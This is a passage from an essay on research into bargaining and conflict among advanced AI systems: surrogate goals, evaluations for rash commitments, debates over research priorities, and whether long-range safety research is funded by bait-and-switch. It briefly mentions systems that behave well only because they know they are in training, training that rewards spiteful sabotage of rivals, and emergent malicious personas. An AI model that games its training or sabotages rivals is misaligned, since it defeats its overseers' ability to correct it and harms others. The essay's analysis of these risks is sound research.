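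In the meeting example, this guarantees each user 1 instead of 0. In the demand game, it would guarantee each agent 40 if the most unequal efficient division available were 60–40. But if one agent could take the entire resource, the guarantee would fall to 0, which is no better than fighting. The result is most valuable when conflict could leave an agent worse off than complete surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their assumptions do not guarantee more than this minimum.

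They assume that programs can read each other's code precisely, that both sides know all the payoffs, and that both sides submit their programs at the same time. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the last assumption may be unnecessary, but that this still needs a more careful check.

### Open objections

The most serious practical problem is that agents may demand more if they expect failure to be less harmful. In the demand game, suppose a safe Pareto improvement replaces a fight worth 0 to each side with a limited conflict worth 35. If each agent still demands 60 with probability 0.2, its average payoff rises from 48 to 49.4. But at the new mixed equilibrium, each demands 60 with probability 2/3, and the average falls to 43.3. The improvement is safe for any fixed pair of strategies, but it can leave both agents worse off if they change their strategies because it is available.

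DiGiovanni therefore considers two conditions that a party might require before it agrees. The first is that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its counterpart participates. The second, which sounds stricter, is that those demands also match what the agent would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not participate. For example, an agent that would otherwise have demanded 50 might demand 60 from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept a softer fallback. It would meet only the first condition. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary, and either could be hard to verify because the other side has to know what the agent would have done in a situation that never occurred.

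The assumption that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate is also questionable. An agent might use crude information about its opponents, such as whether they accept safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness as another obstacle, presumably because refusing a softer fallback can make an agent look more willing to fight. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the program announcing sets of outcomes offers a fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but DiGiovanni has not confirmed this formally.

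DiGiovanni summarises a more basic objection from Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the idea of safe Pareto improvements. Even if an improvement beats the parties' default strategies, it does not follow that they should use it, because some third option might be better still. For instance, a target considering a surrogate goal might do better to stop giving in to threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid this objection by defining improvements over every possible original strategy, instead of over one default.

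DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, partly because earlier decisions could rule these improvements out. In DiGiovanni's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about them, even when given a lot of background. It is unclear how well this evidence will apply to later systems.

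## Can work done now affect how later systems bargain?

Work on present AI systems could affect how later systems bargain even if present behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour. Similarly, an engineer would learn little about how self-driving cars crash from accidents between horse-drawn carriages, but a country that adopted driving on the right in the age of carriages may still do so today.

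Work done now matters to later bargaining only if its effects last until the later systems bargain, change how they bargain, and could not be achieved just as well later. Suppose a developer adds a rule about commitments to its training this year, and each new generation of models has an 80 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that the rule survives five generations is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But if the developer could just as easily add the rule in the fifth generation, adding it now does little for that generation. Early work is therefore most likely to matter where mistakes are hard to reverse, or where nobody will have time to correct them.

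### Systems that can fight before they can verify

Agents that can prove what they know and bind themselves to a settlement should avoid many wars. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on artificial general intelligence (AGI), considers whether these abilities might come too late. As Clifton describes it, early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings, or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee future conflicts. In that case, the first advanced systems may be little better than humans at settling disputes over private information and commitments.

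The longer it takes before rivals can prove their strength, the more likely war becomes. In the earlier example of a rival that may be strong or weak, the best offer led to war half the time when the rival could not prove its strength, and never when it could. If one such dispute arises in each of the four years before proof becomes possible, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. If proof becomes possible after only four months, there may be no dispute before then.

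AI systems could plausibly become able to start a conflict before they can verify one another's commitments, though nobody has established that they will. To start a conflict, a system may need only access to weapons, computer networks or a large budget, and people can give it these things even if it understands little about its rivals. Checking a rival's commitments may require reading a neural network, which is still very difficult. The order also depends on policy. Governments could keep AI systems away from weapons until the systems can make these checks, but a government that fears falling behind may not wait.

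If the argument is right, some failures that should disappear in theory could still do great damage first. The systems in the first dangerous disputes would also be closer to today's systems than the theory's ideal bargainers are, so present findings would be more likely to apply to them. A binding commitment made before those failures disappear could also remain in force afterward. Clifton's goal is therefore for the first teams of humans and aligned AI systems to start from a good enough position to avoid catastrophic commitments and keep improving their reasoning, which doesn't require people to solve the theory of bargaining in advance.

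### Gradual and abrupt development

In a gradual timeline, companies and states might start to delegate serious negotiations to AI systems five years before those systems can verify one another's commitments. Several generations would bargain in the meantime, probably with human overseers and with training methods that descend from today's. In an abrupt timeline, systems might go from assisting researchers to far exceeding them within months. Present work would have different uses in the two cases:

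| Present work | If development is gradual | If development is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how current agents bargain | Useful for the next generation or two, if researchers keep repeating it | Probably out of date by the time it matters |
| Removing training that rewards spite or rash commitments | Developers can find and fix mistakes between generations | Developers may get one chance, and the effect has to survive rapid change |
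| Theory of commitments and fallbacks | People and AI assistants can continue the work | Has to exist beforehand, unless the new systems work it out in time |
| Laws and agreements between developers | Governments have time to adopt and revise them | Have to be in force already |

If AI development is gradual, work done now has more ways to influence later systems, but people will also have more chances to do the same work later. If development is abrupt, work done now is harder to replace with later work, but it is also more likely to be about the wrong systems. Abrupt development might also leave one system so far ahead that it has no AI rival to bargain with. Whether that system tried to do what people want would then matter more than how it would bargain with other AI systems.

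### Decisions that close off better bargaining

DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk is about safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals and simulated conflict, which reduce the damage when bargaining fails. It concentrates on decisions that are hard to reverse. DiGiovanni worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make it impossible for later systems to use these improvements, or remove the other side's reason to agree to them.

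A sensible safety rule could have the first effect. Suppose developers forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody could give approval, and the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because a system could wrongly conclude that it cannot reach anyone, or an opponent could trick it into thinking so. The benefit is also remote, since the exception matters only after a catastrophe.

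The order in which decisions are made now could affect how a later system bargains. Suppose a principal who expects threats plans to build a successor with a surrogate goal, so that threats will target that goal and carrying them out will no longer hurt the principal. If the principal fixes the successor's bargaining policy in advance, it can tell the successor to refuse every demand, because refusing will no longer harm the principal. A threatener who realises this has no reason to accept the arrangement. If the successor instead gets the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own policy, it has no reason to refuse more demands than the principal would have, because it dislikes the new threat as much as the principal disliked the old one.

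Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, though DiGiovanni treats this as an open question. If so, a developer that trains its system to resist all threats now may find that other parties won't accept a surrogate goal it adds later. Delaying every commitment may not be safe either, because improvements might be harder to agree on when one party moves first, and a developer that waited could then lose its opportunity.

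DiGiovanni hopes to turn scenarios like these into a short checklist for developers and AI systems, and to persuade technical staff at AI companies to take low-effort precautions, such as including good material on safe Pareto improvements in training data. The checklist may be useless if most of the risk comes from broad pressures to commit early, since a list of warnings would do little to relieve them. The scenarios describe how lock-out could happen but don't provide evidence of how often it would.

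### Testing for rash commitments

The same agenda includes a plan to test current models. Some tests would check whether a model recommends commitments that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for such a commitment. They would also check whether the model suggests such an improvement when one is clearly advisable. Other tests would give a model definitions and check whether it can recognise a safe Pareto improvement, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and tell settled questions from disputed ones. Evaluators would also give models a high-stakes decision, with enough time and tools to investigate, and see whether they look for alternatives before committing.

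DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations, then let language-model agents negotiate through subagents, and eventually use richer simulations such as Project Kahn, Payne's nuclear crisis game. The evaluators would also try simple remedies, such as giving the model reading material on the subject.

Clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If a model makes an unambiguous mistake in one of every 200 relevant prompts, evaluators need about 600 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. DiGiovanni concedes that it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer to future ones.

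DiGiovanni gives two reasons to go ahead anyway. The Center's researchers expect that designing and improving the tests will be useful in the long run, and concrete examples of failure will probably help them work with safety teams at AI companies. Both reasons hold even if later models don't make the same mistakes. However, a safety team could fix a mistake in one model without affecting the next. Researchers could test for influence directly by training a model to avoid rash commitments, putting it through further rounds of unrelated training, and then checking whether the effect had survived.

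Such training could also do harm. A model that learns to avoid commitments in general might delay one that would have prevented a war. This is partly why DiGiovanni focuses on clear errors and does not try to change how models bargain more broadly.

The work is at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers published the agenda in April and have since posted a brief report on their first tests, but a severe staff shortage is slowing progress. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a guide for possible collaborators, gives only a "rough sense" of which mistakes count as unambiguously bad.

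### Attitudes that may not correct themselves

Some early influences might last because the system they affect doesn't identify them as errors. DiGiovanni cites Cooper and co-authors for the claim that attitudes to decision theory (how agents should choose) are not self-correcting. If so, the attitudes of early AI systems or their developers could affect whether much later systems are inclined to use safe Pareto improvements.

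A Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies of an agent illustrates the claim. With the payoffs from Clifton's agenda, each copy gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers what its choice is evidence for. The other copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so the agent compares −1 with −2 and cooperates. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice would cause. Its choice has no effect on the other copy, and defecting is better by 1 whatever the other copy does, so both copies defect and get −2 each.

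The poor result doesn't show a causal reasoner that its theory is wrong, because it can calculate that cooperating with the same defecting copy would have given it −3. It may rewrite itself to cooperate with copies made after the rewrite, since the rewrite would cause them to cooperate too, but it sees no such reason to cooperate with a copy made earlier. An agent that judges its theory by that theory's own standards may never abandon it, however capable it becomes, though an agent that is unsure which theory is right might still be persuaded by argument, as people sometimes are.

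Some evidence suggests that training can shift these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports this effect in Kimi, a language model, after reinforcement learning on games between copies. One possible explanation is that the copies' choices vary at random during training. A copy that defects then gets a payoff 1 higher whatever the other does, so training rewards defection. The researchers want to measure the effect in more realistic settings and test ways to prevent it. The result is a reason to take seriously the influence of training on a single model, but it does not show that the model's successors would keep the attitude.

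### Leaving the problem to aligned systems

Suppose developers manage to build very capable systems that try to do what their overseers want. These systems would know that wars destroy things their overseers value, and they could ask before doing anything irreversible. They could also study bargaining much faster than people can, and with better information. For example, they could examine advanced systems to find out what kinds of commitment those systems can make, which researchers today have to guess. If such assistants could do ten years' worth of research in a month, a year of human work now would save them about three days. Today's researchers would then do better to work on alignment and leave bargaining for later.

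Clifton and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend giving low priority to questions that aligned assistants could probably answer later, and more attention to how overseers should use those assistants to prevent conflict. But they don't think alignment is enough to prevent it. An aligned system might lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want. If consulting them didn't prevent the mistake, the system could start a war that they would reject on reflection.

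Consultation can fail in several ways. A catastrophe may leave the overseers dead or out of reach, as in DiGiovanni's example. A system might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences while helping them think. In a commitment race, a rival could bind itself before a person has finished reading the question. The overseers may also give a bad answer. For example, a government that has never considered incompatible commitments might readily approve a demand for 60 percent. Clifton therefore suggests a manual telling overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

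These replies justify some preparation, but not an attempt to work out the whole theory of bargaining now. If an assistant needs three days to answer a question and a system makes a binding commitment on the first day, the delay could be decisive, but most open questions are not that urgent.

Early work could also help if alignment fails, for example by changing training that rewards spite. Suppose a system can score 10 while its rival also scores 10, or sabotage the rival and score 9 to its 6. Sabotage is rewarded if the developer keeps whichever system wins, but not if it keeps systems with high scores. Clifton and colleagues argue that developers could remove this pressure without predicting exactly what goals a system will learn. They compare this to human evolution, where an observer might not have foreseen what people would value but could have predicted that they would sometimes want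 to help or harm one another. The argument applies to goals that form early in training, before a system starts behaving well only because it knows it is in training.

Whether research on bargaining can wait also depends on how good AI assistants become at that research. DiGiovanni found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though they could still help with some conceptual tasks. DiGiovanni expects that the range of tasks they can help with may soon grow quickly, but their work will still be hard to check because nobody can quickly verify a conceptual argument.

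The Center is building a benchmark to find out which tasks researchers can safely delegate to models. The tasks might include spotting where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without" an improvement, reproducing unpublished results, or separating important objections from those that only seem plausible. If models become good at planning and negotiating before they can reason this way, the order-of-abilities problem would also apply to their understanding of bargaining.

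### Would other safety work do more good?

Even if early work on bargaining has some influence, other research might reduce risk more. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this case in comments on a 2019 version of Clifton's agenda. The Center's main concern is s-risks, which are risks of suffering that is large relative to all expected future suffering. Shah agreed that such suffering would most plausibly result from conflict and carried-out threats, since an AI system indifferent to people would have little reason to make them suffer. He therefore thought the agenda made sense for someone who believes s-risks matter far more than extinction.

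Shah expected people with other values to benefit more from research on systems that simply do not care about humans, a failure he considered more likely and easier to address with technical work. When another commenter pointed out that questions about credible commitments also arise when humans supervise AI systems, Shah clarified that he did not consider the agenda useless for other purposes and that it could be quite important for strategy research.

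Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argued that aligning individual systems with individual users would not be enough to protect humanity, because many people and many AI systems will interact. But when Critch scored ten research areas for helpfulness, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which includes experiments on groups of agents, got only 2 out of 10, compared with 8 for making AI systems interpretable. Research that helps machines cooperate could also help them exclude humans.

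Critch argues that present research can affect later systems mainly through government, because officials can more easily require something of companies once researchers have made progress on how to do it. This influence could survive a complete change in how AI systems work, since laws may outlast the technology that prompted them. Koen Holtman replied in the comments that regulators already require documentation and audits for medical equipment that contains AI, and could extend those rules to other powerful systems without any technical advance.

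Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked Critch what technical problem would remain once developers could align one system with one user. He thought companies and governments could use the same methods to align systems with themselves, and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions would need to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them. He also thought aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements.

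Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful representative does not automatically make society safer. In his view, systems must also be transparent and visibly fair and beneficial, or they will add to political instability and competition. He thought an extremely well-aligned system might redesign itself to meet these conditions, but he preferred to build systems that met them from the start. The 60 percent case supports this concern, because successors that are each perfectly aligned with a principal who wants the larger share will still fight. Christiano's view is more persuasive if a system would warn its principal about this danger before either side committed.

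They also disagreed about whether research improves the systems that companies release or only brings the release forward. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so progress on reliability mostly changes the date. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so progress would also make the released system more reliable. The same question applies to cooperation. If companies deploy negotiating agents as soon as breakdowns become rare enough, research that prevents breakdowns may bring deployment forward without improving safety much.

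Sammy Martin, later a co-author of the 2022 series, argued that studying current learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal a harmful pattern that a specific regulation could prevent. Martin saw this as a neglected "plan B" in case alignment doesn't solve the problem. Christiano replied that he wasn't recommending that everyone rely on alignment, and that he wanted to understand why Critch considered the alternative so much more important even before considering how neglected it was.

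Shah thought he and Critch disagreed mainly about the relative size of the risks, and Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would cope. He put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10 percent if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. If the risk of catastrophic conflict were 1 percent, a project that removed a hundredth of the alignment risk would prevent, on average, ten times as many catastrophes as one that removed a hundredth of the conflict risk. The conflict project would do more good only if it removed a much larger share of its risk, which is possible in a field with so few researchers, or if the catastrophes it prevented were much worse.

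## Is it bait-and-switch to fund long-range research by citing present harms?

Research on bargaining among future AI systems may be worth funding, but people could still raise the money for it misleadingly. An organisation would be guilty of bait-and-switch if it won support by citing a harm people can already see, such as pricing software that keeps petrol margins high, and then spent the money on research into threats between systems that don't exist yet, without its supporters' agreement. We can check for this by comparing what organisations tell their supporters with what they then fund. Two of the main organisations in this field have published a good deal about both.

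### What the Center on Long-Term Risk tells donors

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) is an appeal for $400,000 that begins with the group's aim of reducing s-risks. The money would pay for one to three researchers to run experiments on language models, another researcher for conceptual work, a community coordinator, and computing.

The appeal does cite failures of present systems. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously much more widely. The Center's researchers helped write the first paper on it, and it is already a problem for a company that sells such a model. But the Center tells donors that it studies malicious personas because they are especially worrying from an s-risk perspective, so a donor who only wants to protect today's customers can see that the money is meant for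 something else.

However, much of the Center's research on when and how to intervene against s-risks remains unpublished, so donors know the purpose but have to trust the Center about part of the work.

Clifton was also open about motives when presenting the 2019 version of the Center's research agenda. The introduction gave s-risks from conflict as the reason for the Center's focus, and added that the questions should be useful under a range of moral views and expectations about AI. A reader asked whether a concern with s-risks led to different technical goals. Clifton replied that it definitely changed which questions came first, but that the agenda favoured directions that would also be valuable to people without that concern. This is a weaker claim than saying those directions would be the best ones for such people.

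### Who pays for cooperative AI research

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, has the broader purpose of supporting research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. On its mission page, the foundation says it prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support. It defines advanced AI to include today's best systems and the more powerful ones it expects in that period. The page does not mention s-risks.

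The Cooperative AI Foundation's first funder also focused on the long term. When the foundation started in 2021, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to it. The nonprofit described its focus as research on how to improve the quality of life of future generations. It became Polaris Ventures in 2022, according to the wiki entry *Polaris Ventures*, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. A later entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, lists existential risks from conflict among its main concerns and the Center on Long-Term Risk among its past grantees. The organization itself also names animal welfare and the risks from fanatical ideologies as concerns.

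The people overlap as well. Clifton led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, and the foundation lists Clifton as one of its trustees and as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. All of this is public, and overlaps are hard to avoid in such a small field. But because of them, agreement among the three organisations that this research is valuable is not much stronger evidence than one organisation's belief. The overlaps also make it unlikely that anyone obtained the $15 million by bait-and-switch, since a funder that sets out to help future generations doesn't need an argument about petrol prices to support long-range research.

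The Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve grants by December 2024. The nine made in dollars total about $2.7 million. Two were for $500,000 each: one helped set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for the game theory of advanced AI agents, and the other went to a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research gave the Carnegie Mellon laboratory another $3 million. Smaller grants paid for work on how language models negotiate and on GovSim, the simulation in which agents share a lake.

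The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists five more grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study how models might acquire goals such as spite. Harvard researchers received $213,707 to develop AI that helps people negotiate in humanitarian crises, and the researchers plan to test it with frontline negotiators.

None of these 17 descriptions mentions price collusion, although Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol market as a case study. Someone who supported the Cooperative AI Foundation in the hope of cheaper petrol would be disappointed, but the foundation doesn't give cheaper petrol as a reason for its grants. It tells applicants that it tries not to fund work that would probably happen soon anyway, and economists were studying pricing software before the foundation existed.

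The foundation has nevertheless justified its work more by present conditions as AI agents have spread. In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) argued that people were building AI tools into critical systems, and that tools which are safe on their own can do harm together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) is about large numbers of interacting agents that belong to different companies and people. It offers money for test environments, research on networks of agents, identity and commitment protocols, and ways to monitor agents already in use.

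That spending plan fits the stated reason well, though the foundation did not expect to name the recipients until autumn 2026. The new partners, including the British public agency ARIA, may not share the first funder's interest in future generations. As the foundation raises money more widely, it matters more that each partner understands which problems the research is meant to solve.

### The charge at its strongest

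Some people who worry about human extinction accuse their allies in AI safety of bait-and-switch. They claim these advocates deliberately blur extinction with discrimination and other present harms to win political support from people who distrust technology companies. One critic's examples include an introductory course that lists a dozen current problems before AI takeover, and safety staff at OpenAI who supposedly gained influence by treating the company's reputation and humanity's survival as one subject. The critic gave these examples from memory, without documents, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

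The charge of bait-and-switch can hold even if nobody lies. An applicant can describe both a real harm and the proposed research accurately, and link the two with a phrase like "multi-agent safety". The donor could still believe that the research will reduce the harm.

An applicant who knows the weaknesses of the evidence has less excuse for using it misleadingly. The two drivers who blocked an emergency vehicle are a memorable example, but an applicant who cites them to suggest that advanced systems will fight is relying on the reader not to know that such failures should fade as agents improve.

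Another, more innocent explanation is that researchers who worry about later systems cannot experiment on them, so they find a hypothesis they can test now, build a small analogue, and mention the distant harm to explain why the experiment matters. Similarly, psychologists who want to understand the human mind may test 20 undergraduates because that is what they can afford, and other psychologists know how to interpret such a study.

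This explains why researchers choose the experiments they do, but it doesn't excuse a misleading appeal for money. A donor may not know the field's conventions, and an applicant can easily say that the experiment is an analogue. The same habit can also mislead donors who want long-range research. They have grounds for complaint if a team with "long-term safety" in its name spends most of its time on toy versions of today's problems.

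### Do distant risks take money from present ones?

Critics outside the field worry more about where the money goes than about how people raise it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that stories about superintelligence draw attention and resources away from present harms. They cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They add that technology companies find distant risks convenient because these don't threaten current profits.

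Loi and colleagues mainly object to a kind of expected-value calculation. Suppose $1 million could lower the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin 10 trillion future lives by one in a billion. On average, that would save 10,000 lives, which almost no project for people alive today could match at the same price. But nobody can measure a change of one in a billion. Loi and colleagues argue that such probabilities are personal judgments, unlike the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses. They accept that work on present accountability and research on distant risks could in theory inform each other. They think this fails in practice because the arithmetic for distant risks always overrides concerns about present harms.

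The objection to the arithmetic is a good one, and it gives people who care about present harms a reason to read long-range proposals closely. But the size of a long-range budget does not show how much funding present causes have lost. If Macroscopic Ventures had not supported cooperative AI, it might well have given the $15 million to another long-range cause.

Taking money from a cause is also different from deceiving a donor. Someone who openly pays for research on surrogate goals, knowing the money could have paid for audits of pricing software, has not misled anyone. An institute that raises money to fight price collusion and spends it on surrogate goals both misleads its donors and takes money from that fight.

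Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats. That is possible, but their argument has the same form as the ones they distrust, because it uses humanity's survival to support work that AlgorithmWatch already favours for other reasons.

### Can one project serve several purposes?

The simplest defence is that a project can have more than one use. The Center on Long-Term Risk has been studying whether a model becomes spiteful when trained on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A company would want to know this before selling the model as a negotiating assistant, even if it knows nothing about s-risks. A buyer who gets a safer assistant loses nothing because the researcher also had a more distant purpose. This defence works only if the project actually provides the nearer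 benefit.

Some of the suspicion also comes from crude labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these two labels mix up four things: how capable the AI systems are, how far ahead the effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and a project can be "near-term" on one and "long-term" on another. Rough placements for four projects might look like this:

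| Project | AI systems | Effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing petrol-pricing software | Current | Within a few years | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Deciding how the law should treat learned collusion | Current | Perhaps for decades | Medium | Moderate to large |
| Training models not to be spiteful | Current and next | Soon and later | Fairly low | Moderate to extreme |
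| Designing surrogate goals | Much more advanced | Mostly far ahead | Low | Extreme |

The legal work may have lasting effects, but it would be unfair to call it long-range research in disguise for that reason alone. The usefulness of the audits is also not evidence for surrogate goals, which differ from the audits in every column of the table.

Crude labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong question. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom had not assumed that it would come soon, and their real disagreement was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. A donor and an applicant may have the same disagreement without noticing it.

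Prunkl and Whittlestone propose being more specific and stating the beliefs behind one's priorities, so their argument doesn't help an applicant who wants to stay vague. If "near-term" is too crude, the applicant can write "current software, with results in two years".

### Agreeing on the work but not on the reasons

People often support the same measure for different reasons, and this usually isn't considered deceptive. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. For example, two people could vote for the same law restricting AI tools that manipulate public opinion, one because of surveillance today and the other because they fear a future government could use the tools to fix its own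 values in place forever.

This fits the audits of pricing software. A consumer group might want lower prices, while a researcher wants data on how agents learn to cooperate, and both can sign a contract for the same audit without accepting the continuity assumption. Stix and Maas say that AI policy is divided partly by a similar dispute over whether failures of present systems are small-scale proofs of later problems or a poor basis for extrapolation.

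The defence does not cover research on surrogate goals that the consumer group never agreed to fund. The two sides of such an agreement can have different reasons for it, but both have to know what they are agreeing to do.

Stix and Maas recognise a related danger, that people may think they agree when they have only accepted a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a certification scheme with particular tests. "Multi-agent safety" can be equally vague, because it covers both the audits and the surrogate goals. They also warn that such agreements can break down suddenly, because the parties never worked out where their reasons differ. For example, if better pricing software stopped colluding, the consumer group would lose interest in the audits, while the researcher might still want to know why the collusion had stopped.

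Their proposal is also in tension with being open with donors. They want the two camps to cooperate partly because policymakers listen more to a united field. They credit scientists who agreed on concrete goals with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and suggest that public quarrels may have reduced nanotechnology researchers' influence in the early 2000s. If unity brings influence, both camps have a reason to keep quiet about differences that donors may need to know about before they decide what to fund.

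### Suspicious convergence

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, treat "suspicious convergence" as a warning sign. It occurs when someone who favours a project for one reason finds that it is also the best project for a quite different purpose. Good projects often help several causes a little, but the best project for one cause is rarely the best for another, because designing it to do as much as possible for the first usually means giving up something that matters to the second.

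Suppose a panel scores projects out of 10, first for reducing price collusion and then for preventing conflict among advanced AI systems. Pricing audits get 9 and 1, surrogate goals get 0 and 8, and monitoring how deployed agents treat one another gets 6 and 6. Monitoring is a sensible compromise but not the best choice for either purpose. An applicant who has always favoured surrogate goals, and now recommends them as the best answer to collusion too, probably decided on them before considering collusion.

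It is less surprising for the same project to be best for both purposes when there are few projects to choose from or when the purposes are closely related. If present collusion and future conflict had the same cause, a remedy that acted on that cause might well be the best one for both. The less their causes have in common, the more doubtful it is that one remedy is best for both.

An applicant can be biased and still be right, so a funder should not reject an argument only because the applicant already favoured the project. The funder learns more by asking what the applicant would do if the evidence changed. For example, new experiments might show that collusion disappears in more capable agents. If the applicant would then change only the proposal's first paragraph, collusion was never a reason for the research.

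Clifton's account of the 2019 agenda does not raise the suspicion of a bait-and-switch, because Clifton never claimed that the work was the best choice for people with other concerns.

### Three tests

A funder can ask three questions to tell an honest appeal from a bait-and-switch. Has the applicant disclosed the main motive? Will the money reduce the harm the applicant cites? Would the funder still pay if the finding about present systems did not transfer to later ones?

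Before funders pay, the applicant has to tell them its main motive, which is the one that decides how it will spend most of the money. A statement about s-risks on an institute's website does little to inform a donor who has only seen a leaflet about petrol prices.

The funder should be able to trace how the money would reduce the harm, step by step. For example, an audit lowers prices only if a regulator or a company acts on it, so a plan for audits should include someone who can enforce the rules.

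The case for funding depends little on the continuity assumption if the funder would pay even if the lessons did not transfer to later systems, either because the present benefits are large enough or because there is a separate argument for the research. Otherwise, the applicant owes the funder an explanation of why the applicant expects the cause of the present failure to persist in those systems.

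Citing present harms to fund long-range research is bait-and-switch if the applicant hides the main motive, most of the money does nothing about the harm that persuaded the funder, and the funder would have refused if it had known. One of these alone does not necessarily make a grant objectionable. Basic research often reduces no harm that anyone can name in advance, and a funder may knowingly gamble that the findings will transfer.

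The Center on Long-Term Risk passes the disclosure test easily. The question about transfer is harder for it because its donors want to reduce s-risks from powerful AI, so experiments on today's models are worth their money mainly if some of the results carry over. The Center tells donors that personas are a useful way to think about how models generalise, which is a reason to expect some transfer, but it makes the point only briefly.

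### A $1 million grant

Suppose an institute asks a consumer charity for $1 million. In its application, the institute describes how pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations and promises research "to protect the public from harmful interactions between AI systems". It budgets $200,000 for pricing audits and $800,000 for research on surrogate goals, which are meant to deflect threats.

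The application does not disclose the institute's main motive. An institute that mainly wanted to lower petrol prices would not spend four-fifths of the money on research into threats between future systems. Only the audits could reduce the harm the application cites. A surrogate goal might make a price war, which is a kind of punishment, less harmful to the sellers, but they would go on overcharging their customers.

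The institute might reply that collusion by simple programs is an early sign of what more capable agents will do. This is reasonable where the collusion comes from incentives. But the finding that would transfer, that sellers who meet repeatedly keep prices high, is a reason to study price-setting by more capable agents. It isn't evidence that such agents will carry out threats against each other, which would have a different cause. So the $800,000 for surrogate goals needs its own justification even if everything known about collusion transfers.

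The answer changes with what the institute does with the larger sum:

| Use of the $800,000 | Effect on collusion now | Value if collusion transfers | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pricing audits | Reduces it, if someone enforces the rules | Unchanged or higher | Unchanged |
| Tests of collusion among more capable agents | Little or none | Helps prevent a later form of the same harm | Little |
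| Surrogate goals | None | Depends on a separate argument | Depends on a separate argument |

Transfer matters most for the tests of more capable agents, and a funder can estimate how likely it has to be for the grant to cover its cost. Suppose the $200,000 of audits would save consumers $600,000, and the tests would save them $2 million if collusion transfers and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of transfer is *t*, the whole grant would save consumers an average of $600,000 + *t* × $2 million, which covers its $1 million cost if *t* is at least 0.2.

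But the charity could also pay for the audits alone. The tests cost $800,000, so they are worth adding only if *t* is at least 0.4. At *t* = 0.3, the whole grant saves $1.2 million on average and looks like a success, even though the tests lose $200,000. Combining a safe project and a speculative one in a single budget can therefore mislead a funder, even if both concern the same harm. An applicant who writes as if transfer were certain makes the grant appear to save $2.6 million.

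The institute could honestly ask for the original $1 million by writing, "Our main aim is to stop future AI systems from carrying out threats. We will spend $800,000 on surrogate goals, which will not lower any prices. The case for them comes from bargaining theory, and we know of no present system that has failed in this way. We will spend the other $200,000 auditing pricing software and give the results to competition authorities. The audits should be useful even if later systems are very different."

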